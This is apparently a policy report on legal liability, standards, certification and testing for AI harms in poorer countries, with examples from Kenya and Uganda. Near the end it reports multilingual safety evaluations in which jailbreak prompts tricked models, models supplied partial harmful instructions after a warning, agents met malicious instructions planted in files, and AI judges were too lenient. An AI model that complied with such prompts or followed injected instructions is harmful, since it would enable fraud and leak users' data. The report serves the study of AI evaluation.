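The EU's 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive would have gone further than either law. It covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover, and gave victims an EU-wide right to compensation. Amendments that took effect in March 2026 exempted most of these companies and removed the EU-wide right to compensation.

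| | 2024 text | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Right to sue | Common EU rules on liability | Each member state's own law |
| When foreign law would normally govern | National liability rules had to override it | No such requirement |
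| Companies must comply | In stages from 2027 (later postponed to 2028) | From July 2029 |

The 2024 text gave victims like those in Karachi at least five years to sue and required courts to apply their national rules even where Pakistani law would otherwise govern. The amended text drops that requirement, so a German court could again dismiss a similar claim under a shorter foreign time limit. Member states can still choose to give their own rules priority, and victims are still entitled to full compensation if a company is liable under national law. National authorities will be able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

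Large American technology companies with enough European revenue will have to comply, and their duties will extend to contractors that label data or moderate content in Nairobi. But all these laws mainly cover the people upstream who help make a product. The directive's downstream duties cover only distribution, transport and storage that others do for the company. They don't cover a customer's use of the product, so a developer would not have to examine whom the Kampala lender refuses. However, a large French bank that owned the lender would have to look for harm there, because its duties extend to its subsidiaries.

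### Effects on suppliers

Companies can also comply by leaving the places where the harm occurs. The best-studied example is a provision of the 2010 US Dodd-Frank Act that requires listed companies to disclose whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. It was meant to cut off money to armed groups, but many buyers left the region instead of tracing the minerals to individual mines.

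*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compared Congolese villages near the affected mines with other villages and estimated that infant deaths near the mines rose by at least 143 percent. It suggested that mothers had less to spend on health care. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) found that fighting and looting increased in areas with many gold mines, where the trade was harder to control. The Congolese government had also suspended mining in the east for six months from September 2010, so neither study shows the effect of the American law alone.

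Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. They found that companies bought more responsibly once their disclosures attracted attention, and that conflict fell in the regions where the listed minerals were mined. Different periods and comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement. An abrupt boycott could have hurt miners before mineral-tracing schemes allowed buyers to return.

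Suppliers can be harmed even when companies don't withdraw completely. *Responsible Sourcing?* (Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues, 2022) found that when multinationals introduced stricter labour and environmental codes, sales and employment fell at their suppliers in Costa Rica, but the suppliers' low-wage workers earned more. In a 2022 survey by the German Economic Institute, about 12 percent of companies said they planned to leave countries with weak governance because of the German law. Plans are weaker evidence than purchase records, and the members of the employer-funded institute had reason to stress the costs.

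These findings support requiring companies to try to fix a problem before dropping a supplier, and helping suppliers that can't pay for the repairs. They are weaker evidence against court claims, because those concern harm that has already happened, and a company can't escape liability for it by dropping the supplier afterward.

### Product liability for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. An injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective or caused the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would remove some of the obstacles that have delayed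 the Niger Delta claims.

The EU's Product Liability Directive will rarely help someone injured outside the EU. Suppose a Berlin company sells diagnostic software in both Germany and Uganda, and the software misses a patient's tumour in Kampala. The patient can sue in Germany because the company is based there. But under the EU's rules on applicable law, the court would normally apply Ugandan law, since the patient lives in Uganda and the company sells the product there. If the company sells the software only in Africa, it also has a complete defence under the directive, because it never placed the product on the EU market.

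An exception could let the court apply German law, including the new directive, if a Ugandan clinic bought the software in Germany and nobody marketed it in Uganda. Most patients will not be covered by this exception.

The Kampala borrowers could not claim compensation under the directive even if they lived in Berlin, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as the cost of a wrongly refused loan. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data.

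In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. People harmed abroad probably lost little, because foreign law would still have governed most of their claims.

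Data protection law may offer the borrowers more. The EU's data protection regulation covers companies established in the EU, wherever they process data and wherever the people concerned live. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Ugandan applicants could argue that the Berlin developer owed them the regulation's safeguards, and sue it for compensation in Germany, if it decided how and why to score them. If it processed data on the lender's instructions, it would have narrower duties. The borrowers would still have to find out who scored them, prove a loss and pay a German lawyer.

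### The moderators' cases against Meta in Kenya

People who sue a foreign company locally don't have to bring the case in its home country. Daniel Motaung, who had moved from South Africa to Nairobi to work as a content moderator, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractor Sama in Kenya in 2022. Other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. They allege forced labour, human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and damage to their mental health. About 185 of them are seeking $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

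Meta replied that it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed both of Meta's appeals in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). The court said that whether Meta did virtual business in Kenya and whether it had employed the moderators were questions of fact for a full hearing. Meta therefore has to defend the cases, but it can still win on both points.

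In an earlier ruling, in June 2023, the employment court called Meta the moderators' "principal" employer, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Court of Appeal later set aside that judge's orders because he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

Settlement talks failed, and in February 2026 the employment court postponed its next rulings, as allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports. In April, the court refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim and ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about her statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. The moderators' lawyer said the ruling opens the way to a full hearing, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons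 executives* (2026). Four years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether Meta was liable.

The claims may still have increased the pressure on the company. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026 a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

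### The Ethiopia case

A separate claim concerns the effect of Facebook's software on the public. Abrham Meareg, an Ethiopian, says the platform amplified hatred during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. His father was a chemistry professor. Gunmen shot him outside his home three weeks after the first post inciting people against him. Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who also faced false accusations on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. They want Meta to set up two victims' funds worth £1.8 billion, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

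In the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service sent disputes to American courts and that Kenya's constitution did not apply abroad. Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) notes that companies can use such terms to confine claims to courts that many victims can't reach. The judge refused to throw out the case, reasoning that decisions by moderators based in Kenya could affect human rights beyond its borders and that this fell within the court's powers. He also asked the chief justice to appoint a bench of at least three judges to consider how far platforms should answer for harm done through AI, whether Meta's algorithms discriminate between regions, and how far Kenyan courts can rule on digital decisions with effects elsewhere.

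Kenya's High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). The April 2025 ruling decided only that the claim deserved a hearing.

Sama was moderating Facebook content in Nairobi when Meareg filed the claim, and stopped three months later. That connection was important because a company that served Kenyan users entirely from servers and offices abroad would have a stronger objection to the court's jurisdiction. Even if the claimants win, they may need an American or Irish court to enforce the judgment unless Meta pays voluntarily or has enough money in Kenya to seize.

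### Remedy against withdrawal

Home-country claims are most useful when local courts can't provide a remedy. *Vedanta* depended on a finding that this was true in Zambia. These claims can also help when politics stands in the way of a remedy, because a judge in London doesn't depend on a government that hopes to attract the defendant's business. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

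However, foreign courts are not necessarily faster. Dyson settled almost four years after the workers sued, and the Niger Delta communities will have waited twelve years for a trial. Kenya's judges have also moved slowly, but they have already considered questions about algorithms that courts in many rich countries have not yet decided.

The objection that liability will drive companies away from poor countries is weaker when harm costs little to prevent. Suppose an AI developer makes a profit of $200,000 a year in Uganda and faces a 1 in 50 chance each year of a $20 million judgment. Its expected loss is $400,000 a year, so it would do better to leave. If $50,000 of local testing a year reduced the chance to 1 in 500, the expected loss would fall to $40,000. Testing and liability would then cost $90,000 a year, less than the developer's profit, so it would have reason to test and stay.

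Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the threat of withdrawal. Meta warned in 2025 that fines in Nigeria might force it to withdraw Facebook and Instagram, then settled with the data regulator and stayed. But Nigeria is a large market. A developer might quietly leave a small one by refusing new customers, and the lenders there would lose a supplier that could at least monitor its own model.

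Few victims will be able to sue abroad, so liability is a poor way to compensate them, but it could still deter a developer that sells one hosted model to many customers. If 200 injured patients win in London, the company has a reason to correct the model for everyone. Lawyers are more likely to represent patients with serious injuries, good records and a rich defendant than thousands of borrowers with small losses.

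Some critics object that rich states would be governing poorer ones. English judges partly answer this when they apply Nigerian law to Nigerian pollution, but they may then have to settle a point of Nigerian law that Nigeria's own courts have not decided. Due diligence laws are more open to the objection, because European legislators choose the standards and Ugandan suppliers have no vote. These laws would be easier to defend if regulators had to consult affected workers and accept complaints from abroad. If the Kampala borrowers could get a fair hearing in Uganda, a foreign court could help more by ordering the developer to hand over evidence than by hearing the case itself.

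### A downloaded model in Kampala

Home-country liability works worst when no foreign company controls the system. Suppose the Kampala lender stops renting its scoring model, downloads an open-weight one and retrains it on its own loan records. The table compares a claim against the new model's developer with a claim against a London developer that built and hosted the old model.

| Obstacle | Hosted model from London | Downloaded model, retrained by the lender |
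|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | English courts can hear the claim | The developer may be in China or the United States, or be a loose group of volunteers |
| Applicable law | Probably Ugandan | Probably Ugandan |
| Duty of care | Arguable if the developer supervised the scoring | Weak, because the developer may not know that the lender exists |
| Proof | Request logs may survive | Only the lender has records |
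| Cost | High, but many customers' victims could share it | High, and each lender's version may have a different fault |
| Remedy | The developer can pay and correct the model | The developer cannot correct the lender's copy |

The Product Liability Directive adds little here. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A company that gives away a model to sell related services might not qualify for the exemption, but the borrowers would still face the directive's limits on where it applies and which kinds of loss it covers.

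The borrowers would therefore most naturally sue the lender, which chose the data, set the cut-off and refused the loans. They would have to do so in Uganda, where the lender might not have enough money to pay them all. Stricter liability for hosted models could make matters worse if developers raised their prices to cover it and more lenders switched to downloaded models.

If a British group owned the lender and dictated its scoring policy, the borrowers could rely on *Vedanta* to sue the parent in London, whichever model the lender used. Uganda could make such claims easier by requiring every licensed lender to name its owners and keep its scoring records for several years.

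## International standards and certificates as a substitute for local inspection

A regulator can ask for a certificate before a system goes into use, whereas a lawsuit can only follow harm. Uganda's regulator, for example, could tell lenders to buy credit-scoring models only from developers that an outside firm has checked against an international standard. The regulator would then need people who can read certificates, and they are easier to find than people who can test models. Weak regulators already rely on outside checks of medicines and aircraft.

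### From standard to accreditation

A standard is a written set of requirements. The main international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so several organisations stand between the text and an official in Kampala:

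1. A developer in Berlin adopts the standard and hires a certifier, usually a private firm.
2. The certifier audits the developer and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks.
3. A national accreditation body confirms that the certifier is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers of AI management systems must be able to do.
4. Accreditation bodies in different countries review one another's work, so that officials elsewhere can trust a German certificate.

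The official should check the certificate's accreditation mark, expiry date and scope, which may be limited to one office or product line. A certificate from an unaccredited firm can look much the same and cost less. The developer picks and pays even an accredited certifier. Plants in Gujarat had the same arrangement with their auditors, who falsified readings.

### Certifying a company and testing a model

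ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records it uses to control its work. The auditor checks whether the Berlin developer has put someone in charge of AI risks, whether it assesses how its systems affect people, and whether it corrects faults. The auditor doesn't run loan applications through the scoring model.

Suppose the developer's yearly risk assessment covers discrimination against women but omits shared phones, because few people in Berlin share one. The developer could honestly earn its certificate while the Kampala lender kept refusing women who share a phone with relatives. A product test on past Ugandan loan applications would reveal the fault, but the result would apply only to the version tested, so an update could make it obsolete. The management certificate would remain valid after the update because it doesn't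 cover a particular model.

Standards for testing products are less advanced. By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents, including guidance on bias and explainability, and was working on 61 more, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Within about three years, the committee expects to have a standard for testing machine-learning systems that stay fixed after training. It expects one for systems that keep learning to take five years or more. SC 42 has also begun working with ISO's financial services committee, and this collaboration could eventually help regulators of digital lenders.

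### The European standards at the end of 2026

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows a "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means officials must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft and publish the standard at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption does not apply until the standard is listed.

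The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026 only one harmonised standard was in place, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, Digital Policy Alert reports. It sets requirements for a developer's quality management system and supports Article 17 of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with how a company works, so following it doesn't show that a particular credit score is fair.

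The number of published documents overstates progress on European AI standards. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the European AI committee and 35 in development. But the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, neither of which gives a developer any presumption of conformity. The standard on risk management is still a draft. The Commission hasn't requested any standards for general-purpose models and points developers to its code of practice instead.

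To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC allow a committee to skip the final vote on a draft if national members support it during the consultation stage. The committee can then leave the members' comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Because comments can be deferred in this way, a country that copies a first edition into its own law may soon have an outdated text.

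A credit-scoring system may have no outside certificate, because Article 43 of the Act lets developers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses, including this one. From December 2027, a ministry in Kampala could ask the Berlin developer for its EU declaration of conformity, but the developer would have written and signed it itself. The declaration would still have some value, because a false one could lead to a fine in Europe. A developer that sells only in Africa doesn't have to make a declaration.

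| Document | Who vouches for it | What the ministry learns |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier the developer pays | The developer has procedures for managing AI risks |
| Statement that the developer follows EN 18286 | The developer, or a certifier if it hires one | The developer has the quality system the AI Act requires |
| EU declaration of conformity for credit scoring | The developer | The developer accepts legal responsibility in the EU for meeting the Act's requirements |
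| Test on Ugandan loan applications | Whoever ran the test | How one version of the model treats Ugandan applicants |

### Who sits on the committees

SC 42 had 49 participating members and 26 observers in September 2025, about 15 percent more than a year earlier. Participating members vote on drafts, while observers can only comment. More than a third of the national bodies were from developing countries, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's plan, which doesn't show how many of those could vote. Developing countries make up well over half of the world's states, so they remain underrepresented. An American chairs the committee until the end of 2027, and the American standards institute runs its secretariat, according to ISO.

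Membership is also a poor measure of influence. The committee has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend its plenary meetings, half of them online. A standards body that can send one person for one week will struggle to follow 61 projects. Attendance is even narrower at the parent committee for information technology, where ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating countries for the May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. Only two of them, Nigeria and South Africa, are African.

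Uganda has no vote on the European standards, because CEN's national members are all European. Even within Europe, critics say that business dominates the work. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of the European AI committee and found that only 9 percent were from civil society groups (Euronews, 2025). The group later complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies controlled the process and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, but that the drafting is up to the standards bodies. It had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

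In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but called for more openness about how they are developed. If European campaigners can't find out who drafted a standard, a regulator in Kampala has even less chance of judging whose interests it serves.

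### The shortage of assessors

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many accredited AI certifiers or test laboratories poorer countries have. The closest figure is the Global Index's count of 23 countries with standards or certification schemes for AI. The best account of the shortage is Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, published in February 2026 by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups. The study draws on interviews with 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia.

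Many certification bodies in developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their work. Training is expensive, courses are few, and skilled people leave for better-paid jobs in rich countries. One interviewee said that ISO/IEC 42001 was still poorly understood. Public budgets for AI safety also differ widely. India initially allocated about $2 million and Brazil about $7 million, compared with $65 million for Britain's AI institute in 2025 and $82 million for the American one.

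Computing power adds to the cost of testing large language models. When researchers at Stanford University tested 30 models in 42 scenarios, access to the commercial models cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of processor time. Computing power matters less for the Kampala lender, because an ordinary laptop can compare the refusal rates from 500 old loan applications. For credit scoring, the shortage of skilled people is the bigger obstacle.

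Tests designed in rich countries also need adapting. A widely used test of bias in chatbots covers race, religion and disability but not caste, a common basis for discrimination in India, so translating it was not enough. Indian researchers had to rewrite its questions, have people check them, translate them into seven languages and design new measures.

Demand for AI assessments is also weak. Most developing countries don't require them, and one interviewee said that the companies commissioning them mainly have foreign clients and are responding to laws such as the EU AI Act. Governments may also fear retaliation. Dias notes that the EU's rules provoked threats of tariffs, which a country dependent on foreign aid would find harder to withstand.

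The study recommends that governments decide which risks matter most nationally, choose how to check them, train assessors, set criteria in law or standards, and share the work with other countries. Where money is short, it suggests starting with critical uses such as health and finance and with checks of how organisations manage AI. Those management checks are affordable, but they would mean relying again on management certificates, which would miss the fault in the Kampala score. A regulator that can afford only one kind of check for lenders would do better to test a few models.

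Twenty interviews can identify causes of the shortage but can't measure its size, and the interviewees have a professional interest in more assessment. Some of their advice is nevertheless a reason not to simply import foreign credentials, because professional standards that are too demanding could put local assessors who learned their trade by unusual routes out of business.

### Medicines

Medicines offer the best evidence that a poor country can rely on another body's checks. In 2001 the World Health Organization (WHO) began prequalifying medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Its assessors examine the manufacturer's data, inspectors visit the factory, and laboratories can test samples. WHO lists products that pass and can remove them if they fail later checks. Large donors generally buy only products that WHO or a trusted regulator has approved, so a manufacturer that loses its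 listing can lose much of its market.

Under a collaborative procedure, WHO gives national regulators its full assessment and inspection reports on a product, and they aim to decide within 90 days whether to register it. They can still refuse registration. WHO also lists regulators whose decisions others can rely on. By August 2025 it had listed 39, none of them in Africa.

In a WHO survey of malaria medicines from six African countries, published in 2011, 28.5 percent of samples failed laboratory tests, but fewer than 4 percent of the prequalified ones did. The listing was therefore clearly useful to a clinic choosing between medicines. The gap doesn't show how much the scheme improved manufacturers, however, because those that apply for prequalification may have been better to begin with.

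International standards and certificates protect people only when products are checked against them. In 2022, at least 66 children died in the Gambia in a poisoning outbreak that WHO linked to contaminated syrups from an Indian company. WHO hadn't prequalified the syrups, India had licensed them only for export, and the Gambia had no laboratory that could test medicines. In 2023, India began requiring laboratory tests of cough syrup before export. The EU has no similar rule for a Berlin company that sells its scoring model only in Africa.

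### Aviation

In aviation, outsiders check the regulator itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited governments' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors examine areas such as aviation law, inspector training and airline licensing, and calculate the share of requirements each state has put into practice. The world average is roughly 70 percent. ICAO can publish serious concerns, but it can't ground an airline.

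The United States adds a penalty for failing to meet ICAO's minimum standards. Its Federal Aviation Administration has assessed foreign aviation authorities against those standards since 1992. If an authority fails, airlines from that country can't start new services to the United States, and American airlines can't put their own codes on those airlines' flights and sell seats on them. Existing flights can continue under closer supervision.

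American aviation safety ratings give governments a strong reason to hire inspectors. In January 2014, when India was about to lose its top rating, its cabinet approved 75 additional full-time inspectors. The American agency downgraded India that month anyway and restored the rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and took more than two years to regain it. A downgrade hurts a country's airlines until its government improves its own oversight, so the ratings don't replace local inspection as WHO's checks partly do.

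A similar rating of AI regulators would have little effect on the Kampala lender. An airline loses money if it can't add flights to New York, but the lender does all its business in Uganda and would lose nothing if the United States gave Uganda's regulator a poor rating. A Ugandan company that sold AI services in Europe or America would have more reason to lobby for better oversight at home.

### What AI has in place of batches and borders

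Relying on international standards and certificates works for medicines and aircraft because officials can identify the product, recheck it and stop it at a border or an airport. Companies and governments also lose something valuable if they fail the checks. Only some of these conditions hold for AI.

| Condition | Medicines | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A labelled medicine with a known composition | An aircraft with a registration number | A fixed version of a model, if the developer keeps it available |
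| Repeated checks | Laboratory tests of batches | Recurring inspections | The same cases run through the model after each update |
| A point of control | Customs and registration | Permission to land | A lender's licence, a public contract or an app store |
| A sanction | Loss of listing and donor orders | Loss of new routes | Loss of the licence or contract, where someone enforces it |

An inspector can check that a downloaded model is the version a laboratory tested by comparing the digital fingerprints of their files. A hosted model is harder to identify because it can change without the lender noticing. But once the lender retrains the downloaded model on its own loan records, the fingerprint changes and the old test no longer applies.

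There is also no customs post where officials can inspect AI. A lender can send an applicant's data to Berlin and receive a score in less than a second. Uganda's closest equivalent to a customs check is the licence it gives digital lenders. The government could require each lender to register the version of the model it uses and report updates, then suspend the licence of any lender that used an untested version. This would not cover a nurse using a chatbot on her own phone, just as the medicines regulator does not control pills sold by unlicensed street sellers.

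The hardest difference to overcome is that an AI system's safety can depend on whom it assesses. Properly stored malaria pills that work in Geneva will usually work in Kampala, although drug resistance can vary. But a credit score that is fair in Berlin may be unfair in Kampala because people there share phones. Uganda could reasonably rely on foreign tests of whether a hosted model leaks data or helps with cyberattacks, but it needs tests with local data and local speakers to check the fairness of a credit score or a chatbot's advice in Luganda.

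### International bodies and shared testing

The international body closest to a testing service is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are government agencies and institutes, some of which test advanced models themselves. Kenya is the only developing country among them, as Dias notes; India and China have AI safety bodies but aren't members. In 2025 members ran a joint test in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The network can improve methods and share results, but it can't make a developer open its model to inspection or withdraw it. Other countries can use the free testing software from Britain's institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

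The United Nations has created two broader bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither inspects AI systems. They mainly give smaller states a voice they have lacked elsewhere. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while at least a hundred belonged to none. Chesterman also recalls that when governments discussed global AI institutions at a UN summit that year, they had no interest in an ambitious new body and no money for one.

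Regional bodies could do more of the checking, but few have started. The African Union's non-binding AI strategy calls for regional cooperation among the union's 55 members, but according to Okolo and Raji, only about 13 African countries had their own AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Southeast Asian governments have agreed on a common template for assessing AI risks. Singapore went further in a 2025 pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers. One tester, based in Canada and Sweden, worked with a Taiwanese recruitment company to adapt international tests to Southeast Asian customers.

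African countries already share this kind of work in other fields. One accreditation service covers more than a dozen countries in southern Africa, so they don't each need their own. A treaty creating an African Medicines Agency came into force in 2021. A shared AI testing centre could start smaller, for instance with the eight members of the East African Community.

Suppose lenders in all eight countries rent the same scoring model. A general test of the model costs $30,000, and checking it on one country's applicants costs another $5,000. Eight regulators working separately would spend $280,000. If they shared the general test and each did its own local check, they would spend $70,000. They would also need far fewer specialists, and could rotate them between countries to keep any tester from getting too close to one lender.

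Such a centre would have to follow WHO's example and give each regulator the full report, because Uganda couldn't learn from a pass mark alone whether the tests had covered shared phones. Each country would also have to keep its power to refuse a system. Data protection laws could hinder this testing. Dias describes a Kenyan research centre that had to use costly methods to assess AI safety because laws in the region restrict moving personal data across borders. The testing centre could avoid much of this problem by sending its software to each country and collecting only the totals.

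### Who bears the cost of other countries' standards

Critics object that a few rich states write the standards and everyone else pays to follow them. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, argues that such an arrangement can't be the basis of a fair global future for AI. He thinks poorer countries lack bargaining power more than legal skill, because they depend on technologies they can't yet replace.

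The cost of certification can fall hardest on local companies. Suppose an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate costs $20,000. That would be a tenth of the yearly revenue of a Ugandan start-up earning $200,000, but a negligible share for a foreign developer with billions in revenue. If Uganda required the certificate from every supplier, the rule could drive out the companies that know most about how Ugandans use their phones and leave the market to foreign ones.

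Defenders of international standards can reply that separate national rules would cost small companies even more. A start-up selling in all eight East African countries might need eight assessments. A shared standard also saves each government from writing its own, and governments can adapt it to local languages and laws. Developing countries can join SC 42 and vote, although they still have to pay for experts to do the work.

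The reply is convincing for vocabulary, record-keeping and testing methods, which needn't differ much between Berlin and Kampala. It is weaker for decisions about which groups to compare or how much error to tolerate, because those depend on who gets hurt. Uganda could borrow the methods and set its own pass mark. It could require every supplier of credit scores to have its model tested on Ugandan applications, and ask only large foreign developers for a management certificate as well. For a start-up, the $5,000 local check would cost a quarter as much as the certificate and could reveal whether its model penalises women who share a phone.

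## Tests and reported cases of AI systems in use

Local tests are worth paying for if a model that behaves well in one country can behave badly in another. National AI safety institutes have tested whether models behave differently in different languages, and researchers have studied AI tools in clinics in Nairobi and in Kano, Nigeria. For most other AI systems in poorer countries, the evidence comes from court cases, a few regulators' decisions and a very small number of audits.

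### Safety tests in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2025 test in which safety institutes from several countries, including Kenya, gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the same risky requests in ten languages. The requests concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and some were written to trick the models into ignoring their rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, and human reviewers judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

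On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. No language fell more than about 10 to 15 percent below English. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language. It could matter more in Kiswahili, where the gap between the models reached 31 percentage points in one category. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

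Some results were worse than the averages. When a prompt tried to trick the model, only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. In Kiswahili and four other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The institutes also had a third AI model judge the answers, and it often accepted these answers because of the warning.

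Translation also caused problems. Some prompts tested whether a model would help infringe T.S. Eliot's copyright. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was legal there. Similarly, a test of lending advice translated into Luganda could carry over the credit law of the country where it was written. In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator and the group Humane Intelligence took another approach and organised an exercise to find harms specific to the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific region, as *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) recounts.

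Vij and colleagues ran their test once per language and, for most languages, used only a few reviewers. A difference of two or three points between languages could be noise. Both models are also now old, so the results are better evidence that safety can vary by language than of how much it varies in current products.

### Tests of AI agents

A second exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others looked harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, or the agent could easily send private information to the wrong person.

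The larger model, whose weights were not public, passed 46 percent of the tasks on average. The smaller, open-weight model passed 23 percent. Only the larger model did better in English. The pass rates mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. An agent that uses its tools poorly can therefore score badly without hurting anyone, and its score doesn't show what it would do once it could use them properly.

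The exercise also used two AI models as judges. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually too lenient, and they treated one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the earlier exercise, the AI judge had disagreed with people no more than 5 percent of the time in Kiswahili. A judge that assesses conversations well may therefore still misread what an agent does. In East Africa, a regulator with two employees that used AI judges to save time would still have to check much of their work by hand.

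### Who could repeat the tests

A country that relies on a test must be able to rerun it after each update. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published record of who did what in the two joint exercises. Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers in the first and wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation for the second, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in either. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring instruments.

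Canada didn't run a model either, so national wealth can't fully explain how the work was divided. The documents don't show whether Kenya wanted a different role. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. If a developer releases a new version, Kenya might have to wait for another country to organise a test.

Computing costs need not prevent a country from running its own tests. The same study covers twelve African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025, and rates only two as highly independent. One of them, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used about 20 hours on advanced chips for its main experiment. The other, a South African project called SAfriSenti, used its universities' hardware and some rented computing, and had no outside funding. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but public records don't show any dedicated computing power. The Ugandan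 and South African projects were much narrower than a full safety test, and testing a closed model would still require the developer's permission.

### An AI aid for clinicians in Nairobi

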